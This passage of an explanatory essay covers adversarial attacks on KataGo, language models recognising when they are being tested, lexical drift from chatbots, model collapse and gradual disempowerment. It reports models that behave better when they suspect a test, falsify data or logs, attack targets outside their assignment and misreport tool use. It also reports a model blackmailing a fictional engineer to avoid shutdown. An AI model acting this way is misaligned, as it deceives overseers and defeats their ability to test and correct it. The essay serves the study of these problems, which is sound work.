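In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's practice games to start from positions in which a ring was forming. As online players found other versions of the trick, he added positions from those too. The original attacker soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired KataGo, and it began winning again.

Tseng and colleagues continued this contest with newer versions of KataGo. They also ran nine rounds of their own, each time training the program against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved program. The table shows how attackers did against each repaired or redesigned program.

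| Program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, latest attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
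| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" was a new fault in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This saves a group of the attacker's stones that had been almost certain to be captured.

After nine rounds of repairs, the program did beat all eight earlier attackers, and the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 positions per move. More search also helped the December 2023 version. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that searching 65,536 positions per move reduced the ring attacker's win rate to 27%. But each repair worked mainly against attacks the program had already faced. A slightly different ring brought the fault back, and training the separate attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program.

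These results cover KataGo versions only up to May 2024. Later versions may well resist these attackers, because Wu can add their positions to the training as he did before. There seems to be no published test of whether later versions resist new attackers. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks, or letting a program adapt while an opponent looks for a weakness. KataGo's network stays fixed during play, so someone who has beaten it once can try the same attack again.

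People need far less training than Go programs to deal with rings. Tseng and colleagues note that players can easily explain the defence to a beginner, and that the variants that defeated the retrained programs are no harder for a person to handle. This supports the idea that people reason better than models about strange situations, at least in Go, although the studies of prediction accuracy gave that idea little support.

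### What helps the players

Training a Go program on games against itself gives it no incentive to influence the people who study with it. KataGo's training rewards winning and doesn't depend on whether a player enjoys the session, comes back or agrees with the advice. That reward doesn't increase if a player misunderstands the game, whereas the video app in the sport example could lower its prediction error by making its user more predictable.

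Players can also inspect the program. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) describes how professionals used to learn by reviewing and discussing top players' games together. Now a player who doubts a program's advice can set up the position, try her own move and see how the winning chance changes. According to *When AI Becomes Routine* (2026), Korean players have AI-assisted review rooms, and game broadcasts routinely show winning chances. Being able to run KataGo's network on any position also let researchers find the ring fault.

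The rules also give the player and the program the same fixed goal, and every game produces a result. A player will lose nearly every normal game against KataGo, but she can tell from her results whether studying with it has made her better, and stop if it hasn't.

The fixed goal is also a limitation. Beheim points out that the programs' advice doesn't account for elegance, excitement or how tiring a position is to play. A professional who cares about these things may win more by following the advice but like her games less, and her winning percentage doesn't measure this.

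Programs that talk could weaken some of these protections. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that models can now explain their moves in English, which should make it easier to learn principles from them. The explanations are not yet reliable. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes a language model that plays Go and comments on its choices. In one position, it played a move that would normally be described as cutting Black's stones apart and punishing an overambitious attack. The model instead described the move as neutralising Black's offensive and giving its own side a solid base, which the researchers call far from incorrect but not very informative. If a company trained a tutor like this on its users' ratings, the tutor could learn to praise their moves, much as assistants have learned to agree with users. A player could still check the praise against KataGo, but most people who ask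 a chatbot about a quarrel have no similar way to check its answer.

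## Developers who test models and models that recognise tests

KataGo's network takes only the board as input, so it plays the same way in an experiment as in any other game. A language model's input includes the instructions, files and messages that come with a task, and these may reveal that the task is a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use.

Developers' main advantage in predicting their own models is that they can run a copy before anyone else does. A model's ability to recognise tests weakens this advantage, because a test helps only if the copy behaves as it will after release. If it doesn't, developers can make their tests more realistic or measure how often the model recognises them. Developers also turn failures found in real use into new tests and improve later models until they do well on those tests. OpenAI points out that this may favour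 models that behave well only when they expect someone to check. This can happen without any model intending to deceive.

### How recognition distorts a test result

Suppose a model deletes files without permission in 10% of the real tasks that give it the chance. A developer runs 1,000 tests of this behaviour. The model recognises 800 of them as tests and behaves well in every one. In the other 200 it acts as it would in real use, so it misbehaves in 20. The developer observes a rate of 2%, a fifth of the true one.

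A developer who observed misbehaviour in 2% of tests and knew that the model recognised 80% of them could divide 2% by 0.2 to recover the true rate of 10%. But this works only if recognition always prevents misbehaviour. If it prevents half of it, the model also misbehaves in 5% of the recognised tests, so the developer observes 6% and the same correction gives 30%. If recognition makes no difference, the developer observes the true rate of 10% and the correction raises it to 50%.

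Discarding the recognised tests would be safer, but the developer can't always identify them. If the model's reasoning mentions being tested in only half of the 800 recognised cases, discarding those 400 leaves 600 tests with 20 failures, a rate of 3.3%. The unrecognised tests may also be more ordinary, and so less likely to prompt misbehaviour.

Recognition can distort comparisons between models too. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. Suppose both models misbehaved 10% of the time in real use and in tests they didn't recognise, but never in tests they recognised. The rate observed in testing would be 2.8% for the older model and 2% for the newer one, a drop of almost 30%, even though both behaved the same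 in real use.

### Measuring recognition

The simplest way to measure whether models recognise tests is to ask them. In 2025, Needham and co-workers asked nine models whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result in that study as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which a model uses tools over several steps. Each score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5.

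Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families they tested, the newest model scored highest. They also found that the scores depend on the choice of conversations and the wording of the question. Every model rated real conversations with Claude as less test-like than those with other assistants. GPT-5.4 usually classified tasks from two benchmarks as tests when asked about their origin, but almost never when asked about their purpose.

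A model may be able to recognise a test when asked, yet not consider during the test that it might be in one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured both for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had a separate copy of the model read each finished conversation and classify it. Two automated monitors then searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 had written before its answers. One looked for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The other looked for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

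| Conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

The copy recognised nearly every test, mostly from obvious signs such as an exam-style question. But on the mathematics problems, the model's own reasoning rarely mentioned grading. The model may not have considered whether it was being graded, or it may have done so without writing it down.

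Outsiders who rely on a model's written reasoning can also miss signs that it recognised a test, because companies often show them only a summary. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning showed clear awareness of a test in 5.1% of cases, while the summaries showed it in 2.6%.

Researchers can also look for signs inside a model that it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared six open models' internal activity on prompts that mentioned a real user and prompts that mentioned an AI evaluator. The difference gave a signal that separated test questions from real conversations in all six models, with scores above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no awareness of a test, and the signal hardly predicted which answers would. The signal may partly reflect differences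 in subject and style between test questions and real chats. It may also reflect recognition that the models don't express.

### A rise during training

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied how a model came to mention tests more often. They examined versions of the model from a training run in the development of o3. The run rewarded success on difficult tasks and came before any safety training. Although the run contained no alignment tests, the share of these tests in which the model's reasoning included a statement that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share on capability tests stayed at zero.

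In a March 2026 follow-up, OpenAI found that metagaming rose on both kinds of test. It also rose in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. OpenAI suspects that thinking about how a task is scored is useful in many kinds of training. If so, other developers should expect it too.

As metagaming became more common, misbehaviour stayed high or increased in many of the alignment tests, so the model did not look safer. Sometimes the model recognised that it was being graded but misjudged what the grader wanted.

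Later safety training had a clearer effect on one test, which gave the model a reason to falsify a log. Metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehavior from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

Researchers can test whether recognition affects behavior by altering the recognition and keeping the test the same. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing internal signals associated with tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehavior, particularly cooperation with misuse. Most of the effect came from one signal, and random changes to the model's internal activity had much less effect, according to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's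 Shortform*. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These results suggest that the original tests made the models look somewhat safer than they are. Anthropic's alternative explanation is that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If it also does this when real users make suspicious requests, the original results were about right, and suppressing the signal only made the model worse at recognising misuse. Developers could check this by counting how often the model considers whether it is being tested during real attempts at misuse.

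Experiments that edit a model's written reasoning have produced conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews two of them. In one, by Schoen and co-workers, adding or removing statements about a test changed how often models acted covertly. In the other, by Knecht and co-workers, similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open models. Both results may be right, since the experiments used different models and tests. A model's answer might also be fixed before its reasoning mentions the test, in which case editing the statement would not change the answer.

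The kind of test a model thinks it faces also affects its behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of one open model, Qwen3-32B, on a set of risky requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it treated a request as a test of its abilities than when it treated one as a test of its limits.

Recognising a test might even make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an AISI evaluation in which the model worked on difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation. It attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled this out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the targets might be simulated. If it attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the test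 is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But AISI notes that other companies' models have wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before taking such actions, so a model that believes it is in a test could still do real harm.

The assumption in the file-deletion example is therefore too strong for current models in general. Recognising a test seems to reduce misbehaviour in some tests, make little difference in others, and possibly increase it in a few. A developer who knows only how often a model recognises tests can't tell how far off the results are, or in which direction.

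### What evaluators concluded in 2026

Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic described evaluation awareness in two later models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, as "significant, and not always verbalized". In *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne reports that Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main behavioral tests.

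Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that good results can be hard to interpret. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% when it had the most time to reason. Apollo, which had only three days for the work, concluded that the low rates of misbehavior provide no substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

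The runs in which Astra mentioned being tested probably can't explain the whole improvement. Suppose it mentioned the test in half of the 10,000 runs and falsified nothing in those. All 17 failures would then fall in the other 5,000 runs, a rate of 0.34%, which is still about a hundredth of Sol's. Recognition could explain the rest only if Astra recognised nearly all of the remaining tests without mentioning them. Apollo's tests can't rule this out, so its caution makes sense.

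### More realistic tests

Developers may not be able to make an invented test convincing just by adding detail. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that in a set of workplace scenarios, awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the setting was. A believable company and emails would not help much if the task were one that no company would assign.

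Williams and colleagues tested models on real conversations instead of invented tasks. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying information removed, from users who had agreed to let OpenAI use their data. To test a new model, they kept a conversation up to one of the user's messages and had the model write the next reply. They could then count how often these replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior. When they replayed conversations with GPT-5.2, a separate copy of the model classified 5.12% of them as tests, about the same as the 5.38% of real conversations it classified that way.

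Replaying a conversation is harder when the model has to use tools as well as answer. If a user has asked it to edit a company's files, the developer must either recreate the files as they were or let an untested model edit the current ones. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate the tools' responses, giving it the original conversation and a copy of the code. A judge shown a real run and one simulated this way, and asked which was real, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

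The method has worked less well with a newer model. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' programming tasks with Astra, and the judge chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, and Sol received 73. Awareness of a test doesn't seem to explain this gap, because it was slightly larger among tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned one.

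### Checking forecasts after release

Developers can also use replayed conversations to forecast how often a model will misbehave, then compare the forecast with what happens. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, fixing their predictions before looking at the data from real use, and applied the same method retrospectively to three earlier releases.

They compared their forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a behavior had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from the replayed conversations got the direction of the change right 12 times, and forecasts from the usual tests 7 times.

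For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations worked about as well overall as simply assuming that each kind of misbehavior would be as common as it had been with the previous model. The replayed conversations gave the better estimate for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed substantially, but for only 3 of the 9 that stayed fairly stable. They are therefore most useful for finding out what a new model does differently, which is what a developer most needs to know before release.

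The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the real product, and say they have since fixed a likely cause. Nothing suggests that GPT-5.4 avoided the behavior because it had recognised a test.

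Rare failures are a more lasting problem. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but at 100 million conversations a day it would happen about ten times daily. Developers still need invented tests for such cases, and models recognise invented tests most easily.

Independent researchers can't usually replay private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outsider could use WildChat to roughly check a company's claims about a chatbot, but it contains little that would help check a model that edits files or runs programs.

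Examining a model's internal activity could complement these forecasts, because it might show that the model recognises a test even when its reasoning doesn't mention it. Outside evaluators seldom have the access this requires for commercial models. Any such findings also need checking against behaviour, since Heidari and colleagues' results show that an internal signal can separate tests from real conversations without predicting what a model will say about them.

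A company can check a forecast against real use only if it releases the model. If the forecast is alarming, the company may retrain the model or withhold it, and nobody learns whether the forecast was right. The published record will therefore consist mainly of forecasts reassuring enough to permit release. It can show how often such forecasts were too optimistic, but not how often a company withheld a model that would have behaved well.

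## Language and ideas that circulate between people and models

Once a company releases a model, people read its output every day, and some repeat its phrases in their own articles, emails and conversations. Some of what they write then becomes training data for new models. The feedback loop that Pedreschi and colleagues describe for recommender systems therefore also applies to language, though a phrase may take months or years to pass from one model, through people's writing, into another.

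Language moving between people and models is easiest to track through single words. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its endings with the real ones. In 100,000 English endings, the model used "emphasize" near the start 5,180 times, compared with 16 times for the journalists. Verbs with this meaning were among the words most characteristic of the model's endings in 24 of the 34 languages.

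Models write very differently from people, even though they are trained on human text. One reason is that this text leaves out most human language, which consists of people talking to each other, as Schneier and Palmer (2026) point out in *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*. Another possible reason is the later training on human feedback. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, suggest that this training may reward words that raters like but most users would never choose.

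### From models to people

Words that chatbots overuse have become more common in writing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites estimates that people used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, and on up to 22% of the content of computer science papers by September 2024. In Juzek's news data, the 20 words the model overused most became 15.1% more common on average between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight.

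None of this shows that anyone's vocabulary has changed, because a journalist can paste in a paragraph containing "emphasize" without ever saying the word. Researchers have therefore turned to unscripted speech.

Anderson and colleagues compared 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts recorded before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six less common. The overall rise was statistically significant, but the rise in "delve", the most famous of these words, was not. At the reported rates, "delve" appeared only about 31 times before 2022 and 50 times after. The mix of speakers also changed. They took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast, but Lex Fridman's episodes got longer, so his show's share of the words rose from about 21% to 31%. "Align" also became more common, perhaps because more guests were discussing AI alignment.

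Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, used a much larger collection. A 2026 revision covers 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged unscripted. For each word, they built a comparison from words that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids, weighted so that their combined use matched the trend in the word's own use before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the period 13 to 18 months after the release, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above its comparison in science and technology podcasts, 32% above in education podcasts and 7% below in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favors most, 28 rose relative to their comparisons, 13 of them clearly.

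The main rival explanation is that these words were already becoming fashionable and ChatGPT picked them up, at most speeding up the change. Yakura and colleagues tested this using 28 false release dates for ChatGPT, all earlier than the real one. The favored words showed no acceleration in the 18 months after these dates, so an existing trend is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Some of the speech may still not be spontaneous, since a host can read out a question written by a chatbot and a classifier can miss it.

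In one experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

People copy each other in the same way, and the effect here was about as large as in conversations between people. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, similarly found that users in real ChatGPT conversations adapted to the chatbot's style about as much as they would to another person's, while the chatbot adapted to theirs far more. The user therefore influences the chatbot's language more within a single conversation, but an ordinary chatbot starts the next one with the same habits, while the user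 may keep using a new word. A chatbot that says "delve" also influences millions of people in the same direction, compared with the few dozen a friend would influence.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

In most of these podcasts, the use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell, ending 15% below its comparison in science and technology podcasts and 30% below in business podcasts. Journalists and social media users had made the word famous as a sign of AI writing, and speakers may have started to avoid it. OpenAI's later models also used it less, and when they edited text, they eventually used it less than people do. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which have received less attention, have remained more common than before.

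People can say "delve" more often without their vocabulary becoming less varied. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) argues that the podcast results don't establish convergence, which would require evidence that the alternatives are disappearing. If people who used to say "explore" and "examine" now also say "delve", they have three words instead of two. Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT avoids had not become correspondingly rarer in speech.

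There is some evidence that writing is becoming less varied. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) describes a University of Southern California study that found a sharp drop in the diversity of writing styles in scientific journals, local news and social media after ChatGPT's release. Such measurements are easy to get wrong. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) withdraws its author's earlier finding that ChatGPT narrowed conservatives' language on Reddit more than progressives'. The original measure was skewed by the length of comments. A better measure found no such narrowing in six million comments, and the two sides' language had finished converging before ChatGPT existed.

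### From models to models

Generated text that reaches a later model's training data can also make rare material disappear. A word that makes up one in every 1,000 words of human text is missing from a random sample of 1,000 words about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A simple model that learned from this sample by counting would never produce a missing word, so a model trained on its output couldn't learn that word. If each model learns from 1,000 words written by the previous one, the word has about a 73% chance of vanishing within five rounds, and an 84% chance within ten.

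Real models learn from trillions of words and can give some probability to words they have never seen, so they won't lose a word this common. But every collection of text contains some things only once or twice, such as a dialect word or the history of a small village, and models can lose these. Models also tend to overproduce typical text, as the face network did when it exaggerated the majority answer, so rare items disappear faster than they would by chance alone.

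In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate replacement text, trained the next version on that text, and repeated the process. Later versions predicted the original articles less well, overproduced likely phrases, and eventually wrote nonsense that the first version would hardly ever have produced. The researchers call this *model collapse*. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original text in the training data at every round.

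Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) based a reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, on that last point, arguing that companies don't throw away human text every time they train a model. When the researchers added generated text to the original data instead of replacing it, the error levelled off. In the word-counting example, a word in the original sample can't disappear if every later model also learns from that sample. Fresh human text can also restore a lost word. If 100 of the 1,000 words in each round come from people, the word has about a 9.5% chance of returning each round.

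The reply is convincing about total collapse, since companies can keep the text they already have, but it applies less to new material. Text from before 2022 contains nothing about a song or a disease that appeared in 2026, and a company can't always tell whether a person wrote the newer text. Han and colleagues add that people's incentives to produce good data can change. Someone who used to answer questions on a public forum may stop if everyone asks a chatbot instead.

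Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for models because people have started to sound like them. New human text does carry some of the models' habits. But the anchor mainly has to supply variety and new information about the world, and people who say "delve" can still describe what happens around them. The study found increased use of a few dozen words and no matching decline in others, which falls far short of the narrowing that would make human text useless as an anchor.

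### Predictions about AI that become training data

People also publish predictions of what AI systems will do, and models learn from them. TurnTrout (2025) raised the concern in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that stories and warnings about treacherous AI could teach models to act treacherously. If so, such writing would be an example of performative prediction.

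Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. Two others learned from the same text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI behaved badly for one version and well for the other. For the fourth, the researchers removed most text about AI. They asked each model thousands of questions that described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned (contrary to what its developers would want). They had written the artificial documents to match one set of questions but not a second set, which was based on a textbook.

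| Training data | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With added texts about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| With added texts about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |
| With most texts about AI removed | 31% | 22% |

The added texts about misaligned AI had a weak effect. Each question had two answers, shown in both orders, so a model choosing at random would score 50%. The rise from 45% to 51% may mean only that the model became worse at telling which answer to prefer, and the score did not rise on the textbook questions. The texts about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to questions they had not been written for. Removing texts about AI also helped, but it removed favorable stories along with frightening ones, so the result doesn't show which kind mattered.

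Tice and colleagues then trained all the models further, in the same way, to be chat assistants. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version that had read about well-behaved AI. The version that had read about misaligned AI now also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that a model that has seen bad behavior may learn to avoid it more easily.

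The experiment has considerable limits. The models were small by current standards, Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and the models chose between two written answers, which is very different from working with real tools. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on some of the same documents, then on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. The documents had the expected effect on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but the effect was smaller than in the original experiment. In tests with realistic conversations or tools, the version trained on documents about good AI did not behave consistently better than the one trained on documents about bad AI, and on one benchmark it did worse.

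Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to safety training that did not cover such situations, so the models fell back on expectations about AI that they had most likely learned from science fiction. The role of science fiction remains a guess, because Kutasov and colleagues did not remove it from the original training data. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas worked even better across their tests, reducing misbehavior almost to zero.

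That last result fits the view of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about dangerous AI. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training shapes a model's values more than web text does, and that one more story is "a drop in the ocean." It adds that if the problem turned out to be serious, companies could filter out the stories or add a million about AI behaving well. Tice and colleagues added about 7.5 million such documents, and the table shows the effect.

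The experiments support the group's claim about individual writers. Artificial documents that made up 1% of the training data barely changed the model for the worse, so a single scenario can hardly matter. But the same experiments show that companies can change models considerably by choosing their training data. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* mentions a $5,000 grant to explore a publishing house for hopeful AI fiction. A company that controls the training data can influence models far more effectively, using documents written by another model.

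### A model of collapse

The studies so far cover a few years at most. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, use three equations to ask what happens if people and models keep influencing each other. H is people's cognitive capacity, Q is the quality of the available data and M is the capability of AI models. The degree to which people hand their thinking over to AI is u, from 0 to 1. Without the terms for outside help such as education, and with some constants combined, the rates of change are:

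- for H: a(1 − u) − buH
- for Q: cH − duM
- for M: eQ − fuM

The letters a to f are positive constants. People gain capacity by thinking for themselves and lose it by relying on AI. Capable people improve the data, AI-generated content makes the data worse, and good data improve the models. Wu and colleagues conclude that people, data and models can improve together when u is low, but decline towards a poor, uniform state when u exceeds a critical value.

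The equations don't support the claim of a critical value. For every value of u above zero, the system has one resting point and returns to it after any disturbance. If a and b are equal, people's capacity settles at (1 − u)/u, which is 4 when u is 0.2, 1 when u is 0.5 and 0.25 when u is 0.8. Data quality and model capability also fall smoothly as u rises. Wu and colleagues place their threshold where the slope of the data-quality curve changes most, but the curve has no abrupt change there.

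The loop between people and models isn't closed either, because Q and M don't appear in the equation for H. That equation assumes that people lose capacity as they rely more on AI, and changes in the models can't make people rely on it less. The equations also have no term for learning from AI, as the Go professionals did, and no variable for diversity, so the "uniform" part of the conclusion is an interpretation.

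A slightly different assumption would produce a real threshold. Suppose a and b are both 1, and people set u at 0.2 while their capacity is above 1. Once it falls below 1, they raise u to 0.8 because they can no longer manage alone. A society whose capacity starts above 1 then settles at 4, while one that starts below 1 settles at 0.25. But people might rely on AI less when its answers get worse, which would slow the decline. Whether collapse is possible therefore depends on how people respond to losing skills and to poor answers, and researchers could study both. Wu and colleagues describe the model as conceptual and not validated against data.

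### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence without becoming less capable. In their view, economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. A company needs workers and customers, a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a song needs people to sing it. If AI systems can fill these roles more cheaply, people may keep their votes and their money but have less and less influence through them.

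A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or content, just as some governments that live on oil revenue neglect theirs. Those companies can then use their wealth to influence the law. AI systems might also write, select and summarise most of what people read, so ideas would spread because they suit the systems rather than because they help people. Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. None of this requires an AI system to seek power, and every step may look sensible to the person who takes it. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of human control could be permanent.

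One objection is that loyal and capable AI assistants would make people better able to prevent this than they are today. An assistant could read every proposed law, warn its user which ones threaten her interests, and help her organise with others. Defenders of the argument can answer that knowing about a problem may not be enough. A company that keeps human managers may lose to one that doesn't, even if the owners of both would prefer to keep them. Whether this answer holds depends on how strong the competition is and on whether governments can agree on limits, as they have for some weapons and pollutants.

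Another objection is that if people owned the AI systems, they could all live as retired people do, on pensions and investments, with their property protected by law. But many people own almost nothing, and retired people live in states that still need other citizens. The evidence from oil states is also mixed, because Norway has remained a democracy with a large oil income. It had strong institutions before it found oil, which suggests that the outcome depends on what people set up before they lose their bargaining power.

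The evidence about language only weakly supports either side. Chatbots changed how people talk without anyone planning it, which fits the idea of influence through many small steps. But speakers and OpenAI reversed the best-known change, the rise of "delve", within about two years. Giving up the word was easy, whereas a company that gave up AI managers might go bankrupt.

### Who could notice the drift

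Speakers are unlikely to notice this influence themselves, since 97% of the people in the picture game did not mention the chatbot's vocabulary. Researchers can compare today's language with text and recordings from before 2022, but this is getting harder. Yakura and colleagues could trace ChatGPT's influence partly because one model with unusual language patterns dominated the market for about 18 months. People now use many models, and often nobody can tell whether a person wrote a given text. Anderson and colleagues say stronger evidence would require following the same speakers for years and recording how much AI-generated language they encounter.

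AI companies have more data and control than outsiders. They know what their models say and what text the models are trained on, and they can change a model's habits for every user at once. They can also compare versions trained on different texts, as Tice and colleagues did, which outsiders can afford to do only with small models. But no company can observe the whole loop, because people who pick up a phrase from one company's chatbot may write the text that another company trains on.

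Drift in ideas is harder to correct than drift in vocabulary. Researchers can check whether people say "meticulous" more or less often than they did in 2019. If people came to expect less privacy or to trust machines more, surveys could record the change but not show whether chatbots had caused it or whether people had good reasons for changing their minds.
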